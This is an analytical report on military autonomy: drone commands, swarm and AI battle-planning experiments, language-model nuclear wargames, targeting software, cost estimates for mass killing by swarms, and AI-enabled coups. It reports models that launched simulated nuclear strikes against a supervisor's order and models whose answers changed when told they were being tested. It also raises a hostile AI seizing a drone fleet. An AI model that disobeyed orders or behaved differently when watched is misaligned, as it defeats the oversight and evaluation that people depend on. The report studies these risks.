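Two American organisations have used the name Autonomous Warfare Command. SOUTHCOM (2026), the US command responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced the first and smaller one on 21 April 2026. The unit is meant to operate "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms" for work such as fighting drug cartels and responding to natural disasters. Eight days after the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon have a command for autonomous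 warfare, and officials would not clarify whether he meant the same one, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026).

The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, created an office to oversee unmanned systems across the armed services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star command with "service-like authorities" and gave that office a year to prepare it under the name Project Agincourt. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The new command is meant to supply and support the regional commands that fight wars, rather than replace them.

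The command is still only a plan. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may need to pass a law giving it the purchasing powers Hegseth wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version with narrower powers, according to National Law Review.

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and integrates autonomous systems. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before, and it is the clearest sign of how serious the Pentagon is about these systems. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the total request for drones and defences against them at nearly $74 billion.

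Russia and Ukraine reorganised earlier, and Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that both have set up separate drone forces in the past couple of years. Russia's defence ministry has also been recruiting university students with computing and engineering skills for its drone units. Reuters describes China and the United States as the two main drivers of advanced AI, and reports that security experts in both countries want limits on its military uses. The report shows concern about a race, but it doesn't show how far China's armed forces have got with weapons that choose targets.

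Despite the American command's name, much of what it buys may be remotely controlled, since the Pentagon's budget documents put "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in a single category. Crew sizes would be a better guide to autonomy than names or budgets. If weapons that choose their own targets became common, the number of people behind each strike, now three to six, should fall sharply, because the software would replace the pilot and the commander who makes the decision. Drones became the main killer in Ukraine while people still did both jobs. A state that can train enough crews therefore doesn't need autonomous weapons to kill on this scale, but a small group without enough crews might.

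## Exercises and experiments with swarms and AI command

An army could manage with far fewer drone crews if one person could direct a whole swarm, and with a smaller headquarters if software could do the planning. Armies and researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in conditions much easier than war.

### One commander and a hundred drones

DARPA tested large swarms in a programme called OFFSET, which ended with a field trial at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. Drones and small ground robots had to search and surround buildings in a mock town. Raytheon, which led one of the teams, said one person had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate how hard the team's swarm commanders were working. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes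 at a time, and the commanders still completed their missions.

One person cannot steer 130 drones individually, so the commander in the trial chose a prepared tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software picked the drones and planned their routes. The trial showed that one person can assign tasks to a large swarm. Because printed markers stood in for enemies and bombs, it did not show how many drones would get through real jamming and gunfire.

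Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, typically with one scout drone and two bombers. A person approved the attack, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when. The mission took a crew of three instead of nine, which helps a unit short of soldiers but still requires one person per drone.

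Approving attacks takes more attention than supervising a search. If each of 100 drones found a possible target every ten minutes, the swarm would send ten requests a minute. At 30 seconds per check, that would keep five people busy without a break, while a single operator would have six seconds per request. An army that wanted one person to run such an attack would have to accept hasty checks, send most of the drones to targets chosen beforehand, or let the software choose targets.

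### The Ukrainian team at Hedgehog 2025

In May 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. According to a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026, a team of about ten Ukrainians, part of a larger opposing force, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in about half a day. The NATO troops were easy targets because, according to one participant, they walked around without disguise and left their tents and vehicles in the open.

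The strikes were simulated, so the score depends on what the exercise counted as a hit. Ukraine's own figures for 2025 imply that it used roughly three to seven drones for every target hit. At that rate, 47 successful strikes would have taken between about 140 and 330 drones, which is a lot for ten people to prepare and fly in half a day. The targets were probably much easier than Russian ones, and the exercise probably also credited strikes that would often have failed in combat.

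Hedgehog is good evidence that a NATO force that hasn't learned to hide from drones would suffer badly. It provides little evidence about AI command, because people decided what to attack after the Ukrainians shared what they saw through their army's Delta map. The small team's advantage came mostly from experience, cheap drones and quick communication between the people who found targets and the people who hit them.

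### AI plans against human plans

The US Air Force has compared software with military planners more directly in a series of experiments called DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025. Teams of programmers, most from private companies, had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force claimed that the first tools made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. A related experiment called MASH connected several tools in May 2026.

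| Experiment | Task | People working without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, August 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Solve problems involving air, sea, space and electronic warfare | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans workable |
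| MASH, May 2026 | Identify targets, match weapons to them and write plans | 50 to 60 minutes for one task, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The AI in DASH-2 planned quickly, but some of its plans would not have worked, according to Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, which made them harder for a person to catch than obvious errors. In the official account *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Henley (2025) calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true if the human plans also had flaws.

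Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, about 90 of 300 solutions would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300. In practice, the officer would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter as much as the final human decision.

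DASH-3 produced the most impressive result. Military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

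- The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use.
- The people normally work with classified networks and data, but the experiment used unclassified substitutes.
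- Writing possible plans is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that units can carry out.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the ordinary performance of the people. The best human team may have done much better than 48%, and the weaker tools presumably did worse than 97%. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which caused errors in DASH-2. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand.

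The result is still relevant to real war, where staff also face unfamiliar problems while tired and rushed, and forget things they read that morning. Software that can recall everything in 20 pages of missile and jammer statistics has an advantage at this step.

Linking the steps is harder. If each of the 13 steps were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, only 67% of plans (0.97¹³) would be free of mistakes. People could raise that figure by catching some of the errors along the way, but this would slow the process. MASH linked three steps using tools from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026) reports that the tools exchanged data successfully, but that the Air Force was still analysing the results and gave no error rate. The Air Force's next DASH put a Space Force officer in charge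 of a mixed crew. The published account, Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026), has no performance figures either.

In the published results, Air Force evaluators judged whether plans were workable, not whether they beat an opponent. An enemy who learned that the software always preferred the safest route for bombers could put missiles along it, and a plan that evaluators had passed would then get the crews killed.

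### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI behaves against an opponent, researchers have mostly had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play national leaders in invented crises. In the best-known early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run several countries at once, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose actions ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

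*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes after a supervisor had ordered them not to. For an army, disobeying orders is a worse failing than aggression, because obedience is the minimum it expects of subordinates.

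In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither could see the other's choice until both had made one.

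At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland. The only game without tactical use appears to have been one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

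The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Only one of these wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six of eight matches. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and were unprepared when it attacked near the end. Testing it only without a deadline would have made the model look safe, and perhaps too passive to be useful.

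### How much the simulated wars prove

Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the study led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. But Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action in a turn generally gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Using nuclear weapons reduces both sides' forces, but the game continues and one side can still win. All 21 games had a winner, whereas a real leader who started a nuclear war would not expect victory to be decided by such a score.

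A re-test described in War on the Rocks supports this criticism. The models found ways out of the crisis in the first version, and again in the second, when the experimenters gave one side more nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when the experimenters told that side to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms. The objective made a bigger difference than the extra weapons, which is only partly reassuring because armies also give their commanders objectives.

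A much larger test gave far lower rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Every model recommended actually using them in less than 2% of answers.

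GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the number of decisions per game explains part of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, or about 31 decisions a game. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from rules that reward escalation and from opponents that retaliate.

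The answers in the larger study were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times and got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The changes between identical runs are harder to defend, since a staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

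Telling a language model that it is being tested can change its answers about war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate how willing they would be to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when that sentence was included, and every model's score went down.

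The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. There was no clear general increase in the weight on civilian deaths. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But an army that openly tests a model's values could approve it based on answers the model wouldn't give in a headquarters.

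Few studies put people through the same exercises as AI, so these results don't show whether AI would be more reckless than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gives models the same briefings and choices as human trainees, calls such comparisons scarce. In a 2024 comparison that Payne cites, language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. People in wargames may also take risks they would avoid in office, because they know that nobody will die.

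The simulations are better at exposing faults in a model than at predicting wars. A model that reverses its advice when someone adds a deadline or repeats a question is a flawed adviser, whatever the true rate of escalation would be, because real crises have deadlines and worried officers repeat questions. A good score in a simulation is little evidence that a model is reliable, since the next prompt may contain a detail that nobody tested.

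### Targeting systems in service

Armies already use decision-support software in war, but for narrower tasks than running a country in a crisis. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Officers decide which targets to attack.

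Maven appears to save a great deal of labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, had matched the targeting performance of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. That hundredfold cut is far larger than any ground robot has achieved at the front. But the comparison overstates Maven's effect, because the 2003 staff were fighting a war rather than running an exercise, and some of the gain comes from shared digital maps and faster networks rather than AI.

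Armies publish little about these systems' errors. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then. But a system can make a headquarters much faster even if it is worse than a soldier at recognising tanks, as long as someone competent checks the picture before anyone fires.

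People who approve targets chosen by AI may not check them carefully. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army accepted an error rate of about 10% and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, including about 18 mistakes that such a short check could not catch.

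People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. As the software improves, checkers find errors less often, and the time spent checking becomes harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing (studies of how people actually use a system) for military decision support. An audit log can show that an officer approved 180 targets in an hour, but only after the 18 wrong houses have been hit.

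### From advice to command

Software can already advise a military staff. In seconds, the DASH tools and Maven find options that tired people would miss. Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use and that none could replace human planners by itself. A lieutenant who took part called some of the results "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. The staff still has to know enough to spot what is missing from them.

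Replacing the whole staff would take much more, because a headquarters also has to work out which reports are false, notice when the plan has stopped working, settle arguments between units that want the same aircraft, and explain to a brigade why it must hold a bad position. None of the experiments above had software do all this for weeks against an opponent trying to mislead it. Partial replacement has gone far in targeting, if Probasco's figures are roughly right. The 20 people who remain have more power over each decision than any of the 2,000 had, but less time to think about it.

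Whether anyone can intervene in an AI's commands depends less on how good the software is than on how an army connects it. Suppose that a program recommends a strike and a colonel has two minutes to reject it. If the army cuts that to five seconds, the colonel is still there but can't do much. If the program sends orders straight to a swarm that keeps flying when jamming cuts its link to headquarters, nobody can call the swarm back. An army could make either change without a better program. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 moves in this direction, as it describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. Any army facing a rival that reacts in seconds would have a reason to follow.

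An army could therefore give software real command long before it could do a staff's job well. The tools that wrote faulty plans in DASH-2 took eight seconds, while the officers who would have to catch the faults took far longer.

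## Calculations of mass killing by autonomous weapons

Drone crews in Ukraine kill or wound tens of thousands of soldiers a month, but each strike takes several people's time. Some researchers argue that once software does those people's jobs, cheap drones could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, without AI that comes close to general human abilities. Nobody has attempted such an attack, so these researchers rely on calculations. Most of the disagreement is about how many people would die for each weapon launched.

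### The argument behind "Slaughterbots"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. He thinks campaigners made a mistake by concentrating on accidents, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun. Russell (2022) worries more about weapons that work as intended:

1. A weapon that finds and attacks people by itself needs no operator.
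2. One person or a small group could therefore launch as many as they could afford.
3. Such weapons could be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun, so a buyer could afford a great many.
4. The number of deaths would then depend on how many weapons the attacker bought, and no longer on how many people would agree to fight.

Russell repeated the argument to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He suggested that the weapons could cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and that launching them in very large numbers would have "the same lethal effect as a hydrogen bomb".

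Russell and a team of film-makers turned the argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI. They first showed it at a UN weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, the head of an arms company advertises tiny drones that hunt people, and unknown attackers then use them against members of the US Congress and university students. Many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russia now fields the V2U, an attack drone that reportedly picks its own targets, though it is much larger than the drones in the film.

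The second step of the argument leaves out a lot of labour. Suppose an attacker wants to launch 2 million drones, and each crew of four can fly ten a day (an assumed rate). With 2,000 crews, or 8,000 people, the attack would take 100 days. Autonomous weapons would need no pilots and could all attack at once, but people would still have to build, store, charge and move 2 million machines. A large state can already find 8,000 drone operators. Autonomy would let it attack faster and without depending on thousands of people who might refuse to kill civilians.

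Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the American think tank CNAS, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence will exist, governments will fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists will be able to organise large coordinated attacks. Governments have since bought millions of small armed drones, but for fighting armies. Defences exist, although many drones get through them. The last two assumptions matter only if the attacker is a terrorist group, because a government that wanted to kill part of a population would already own the weapons.

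### The price of one death

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has estimated what such killing would cost. According to Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who studied military AI at a Cambridge centre for catastrophic risks, he suggested that a mass-produced weapon could cost $100, that half of the weapons would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. The cost per death is then:

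($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400

At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% success rate. If one weapon in 50 killed someone, the cost per death would be $10,000.

Founders Pledge describes Aguirre's estimate as below $400 and writes that Ukraine's drones are "almost there", at around $1,000 for each Russian soldier killed. The $1,000 figure looks low. If Ukraine used 200,000 to 500,000 drones a month from January to October 2026, it used roughly 7 to 17 for each of the 302,000 Russian casualties that its defence ministry attributes to drones. If one in three of those casualties died, Ukraine used 20 to 50 drones per death, which would cost $10,000 to $25,000 at a typical price of about $500 for an FPV drone.

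This calculation instead overstates the cost per death, because many of the drones it counts were used only for surveillance or to attack vehicles. The true cost probably lies between the two estimates. Founders Pledge's figure would be about right if it counted two drones per death and left out most of the misses.

Ukraine's drones have pilots, so their cost per kill is weak evidence about weapons without pilots. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* (2026) states that fully autonomous AI weapons are not currently in use. That claim is too strong if Russia's V2U works as described, but nobody has published a success rate for the V2U.

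### How many weapons it would take

The number of weapons an attacker needs is:

weapons needed = intended deaths ÷ deaths per weapon launched

The published version of the Cambridge chapter, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), counts an event as a global catastrophe if at least a million people die, across several regions of the world, within a few years. A million deaths in one country would not meet that threshold, but they would be a mass killing in any ordinary sense.

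The high rate in the table is Aguirre's assumption, and the low rate is the least favourable Ukrainian estimate. The costs are based on $100 per weapon, doubled to cover delivery.

| | High rate: one death per 2 weapons | Low rate: one death per 50 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | 5 million |
| Weapons for 1 million deaths | 2 million | 50 million |
| Cost of 1 million deaths | $400 million | $10 billion |
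| Time for Ukraine to use that many drones | 4 to 10 months | 8 to 21 years |

At the high rate, one country at war already uses enough drones in a year to kill a million people. At the low rate, the attacker would need ten times the roughly 5 million drones that consumers bought worldwide in 2020. A rich state could still afford the $10 billion cost, which is less than a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group for 2027. If each weapon cost $500 instead of $100, the total would rise to $50 billion, and only a few governments could pay it.

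Neither rate is a good estimate for an attack on civilians. People in a city at peace don't hide from drones as soldiers in Ukraine do, so the rate could be much higher. But Russell told the Lords committee that human pilots would remain more effective than autonomous weapons "for the foreseeable future", which is a reason to expect a lower rate.

### Range, shelter and defence

A weapon kills someone only if it works, arrives, gets past the defences and finds a person in the open. The chances of these steps multiply, so several moderate obstacles can greatly reduce the number of deaths. In the following example, the attacker wants to kill 100,000 people. The calculation starts from Aguirre's rate, and the other fractions are invented.

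| What changes | Deaths per weapon | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| Defences stop half the weapons | 0.25 | 400,000 |
| People take shelter, and four in five of the remaining weapons find nobody | 0.05 | 2 million |
| A fifth of the stock fails or runs out of power first | 0.04 | 2.5 million |

None of these obstacles would stop the attack alone, but together they raise the number of weapons more than twelvefold.

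The short range of small drones mainly raises the cost of an attack. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, based on 2018 prices and technology, Turchin notes that small drones could fly for only about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres. An attacker would have to bring them close to their victims, and Turchin expects the carriers to cost more than the drones. If so, doubling the price, as Aguirre does, would not cover delivery.

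The rate of killing would fall during the attack as people left the streets and took shelter. Turchin argues that people can't stay in a basement for more than a few days, but the attacker could exploit this only if it could keep sending weapons or its weapons could wait. A drone that flies for ten minutes can't wait long, so the attacker would need more drones every day while the country's army searched for their source.

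Jamming can still prevent these weapons from coordinating, even though they have no pilot to be cut off from. If a million weapons each picked a victim at random from a million people, about 37% of the weapons would be wasted on people another weapon had already picked.

Defences can work much better than the example assumes. If only a tenth of the weapons got through, as with Ukraine's long-range drones, an attacker would need ten times as many as without defences. Turchin assumes it would take hundreds of drones to kill each person in a bunker, warship or defended base. He doubts that anyone could defend a whole population this well, since good protection is expensive and covers few people. Ukraine has shown that a country at war can improve its defences within months, but an attack on an unprepared city might be over in hours.

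### Turchin's conditions

Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, asks when drones could kill nearly everyone. He starts with a deliberately crude model in which each drone kills one person and nobody has any defence. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. This budget allows $10 per drone if every drone kills someone. At $1 per drone, the attacker could buy enough drones for nine out of ten to fail.

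He then turns the usual objections into conditions, all of which would have to hold:

| Turchin's condition | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after AI good enough to drive a car fits into a small drone | Undecided. Superintelligence doesn't exist, but cheap drones don't yet have that kind of autonomy either |
| A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1 | No. FPV drones cost hundreds of dollars |
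| Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger drones | Only for large long-range drones, which cost far more |
| Drones can get through defences and outnumber the people they target | Partly. Many get through at the front, but far fewer on long flights, and there are not nearly enough of them to outnumber a large population |
| Cheap mass production comes together with intense conflict or an arms race, and with cyberattacks or command errors that could turn swarms on civilians | Partly. States are racing to build drones, but none openly plans to use swarms to destroy populations |

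His abstract words the last condition as a global military posture that encourages swarms as a strategic weapon able to kill civilians.

Unlike the other conditions, a delay in superintelligence matters only because it would give people time to build huge drone swarms before a more powerful technology overtook them. It wouldn't make the drones deadlier. If superintelligence came early, any large drone fleet that already existed would still be dangerous, and Turchin himself suggests that an advanced AI might take one over.

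The price condition is the furthest from being met. Turchin expected mass production to cut the cost of drones, with a sevenfold fall for a thousandfold increase in output. That is a fall of about 18% each time output doubles, which is not an extreme assumption. But he also relied on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, more than ten times the number that Maas and her co-authors give for 2020.

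He thought it might be possible to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Building 10 billion at a rate of 500,000 a month would take almost 1,700 years.

Turchin puts the chance of extinction by drone swarm at 1%, but doesn't derive the number or say what period it covers. He thinks drones are much more likely to add to the damage in a world war. His conditions for extinction are stricter than those for a smaller atrocity. Aguirre's $100 weapon is at least ten times too expensive for killing everyone on Earth, but cheap enough for killing a million people.

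### What else a state could use

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms could cause mass casualties in cities but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They argue that very small drones lack the power and range to do much more than reconnaissance, and that factories produce too few of the larger ones. In 2019, the defence information company Jane's estimated that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

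The war in Ukraine has made that part of the argument out of date. Ukraine uses at least a hundred times as many drones every month as Jane's expected the world to buy in ten years. Jane's was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but cheap drones have made much higher numbers realistic. Maas and colleagues did allow that a state facing a powerful rival might expand production quickly, and they noted that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

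Their other objection, which has held up better, is that a state that wants to kill on this scale may already have a better way to do it. They cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead, about what Aguirre's swarm would cost to kill 100,000 people. A state that already has the warhead gains little from the swarm. They also quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most nuclear weapons built since.

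A state without nuclear weapons would need a long, costly programme to build them and fissile material, which other countries watch closely, whereas drones use parts that anyone can buy.

Russell replies that a swarm can do things a nuclear weapon can't. The attacker could select victims by age, sex or ethnic group, and would leave the buildings intact and the land free of radiation. The attacker could also increase the killing from ten people to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line that would make other countries respond. Turchin adds that an attacker might hide its identity or frame someone else.

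The point about selectivity is convincing, at least for a government that wants to destroy a minority and keep the territory. The software would make many mistakes if it judged people by their appearance, but a government prepared to commit genocide might not care. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that armed autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction, partly because they can't tell civilians from soldiers. This is compatible with Russell's view, since only a lawful army needs weapons that can make that distinction.

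Governments have carried out genocides without autonomous weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, something like 800,000 people were murdered in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. But the organisers had to recruit, arm and pressure well over 100,000 people to do the killing. Autonomous weapons would matter most to a ruler who couldn't find that many willing killers. Maas and colleagues name internal repression and genocide among the cases researchers have studied too little.

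Deniability is a weaker advantage, because it gets harder to keep as the attack gets bigger. A few dozen drones could come from almost anyone, but few organisations could secretly build 2 million. A large attack could still be deniable if companies sold such weapons as freely as rifles. Russell fears that they will, and points out that about 100 million AK-47s are already outside government hands.

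Scholars also dispute whether swarms belong in the same legal class as nuclear weapons. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist quoted in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, could accept a ban on small autonomous weapons that target people but doubts that they are comparable to weapons of mass destruction. He is right about the weapons that exist now, but Russell's claim is about what they would become if someone produced them by the million.

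### Who could do the killing

On these numbers, a large state could kill a million people with autonomous weapons if it spent several years and perhaps tens of billions of dollars preparing. It would need software that recognises people, which is far simpler than general AI.

A terrorist group would find mass killing much harder than a state would. Turchin cites an attack on a Russian base in Syria by 31 homemade drones, but even under Aguirre's generous assumptions, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 weapons. Russell told the Lords committee that Islamic State could not have set up a factory to make millions of these weapons, though it did convert small numbers of civilian drones. He added that autonomy brings no particular advantage at that scale, because a group can find enough pilots. A group could still kill hundreds of people, or far more if it could buy or steal a state's mass-produced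 weapons.

This is why Russell wants a ban to cover the manufacture of the weapons, not the software, which he thinks nobody can contain. In 2019 he took part in a meeting where supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons considered a compromise that would set a minimum size and explosive charge. This would rule out swarms of small weapons aimed at people but let states keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. It was modelled on an 1868 declaration that banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thinks such a rule would be better than nothing, but that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit.

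In each of these calculations, people buy the weapons, choose the victims and give the order, and the weapons work as their owners intend. A government that built millions of them for defence would also create an unintended danger, since a hacker, a mistaken command or a hostile AI system could turn them on the public. Turchin notes that software misusing such a fleet would not need to be superintelligent, because the fleet's owners would already have built and deployed the weapons.

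## Scenarios in which machine armies seize power or start a war

Seizing power depends on a force that obeys orders, but human soldiers sometimes refuse. A leader might replace them with robots, or AI systems might seize power for themselves. Automated armies could also start a war that no leader wanted.

### Why coups need willing soldiers

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace these people with machines that obey only him. The robots they have in mind could do everything a soldier does, but don't exist yet.

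The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much a refusal can matter. Eight senior officials, including the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent about 4,000 soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the republic's parliament and called on people to resist. Tens of thousands gathered to protect the building.

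During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, the plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha group, an elite assault unit, to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers inspected the site, concluded that an attack would kill a great many civilians, and refused. Several army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. On the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed. Officers had reason to exaggerate their defiance afterwards, and the plotters may never have given a firm order. Still, the plotters commanded more than 3 million troops on paper and couldn't find a few hundred willing to take the building.

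In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's thesis in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without killing their own countrymen. A plotter therefore tries to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded. He may capture a radio station and announce victory, or call the generals together, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each general concludes that the others support it. In Moscow, Yeltsin's speech from a tank showed every officer that the outcome was still open.

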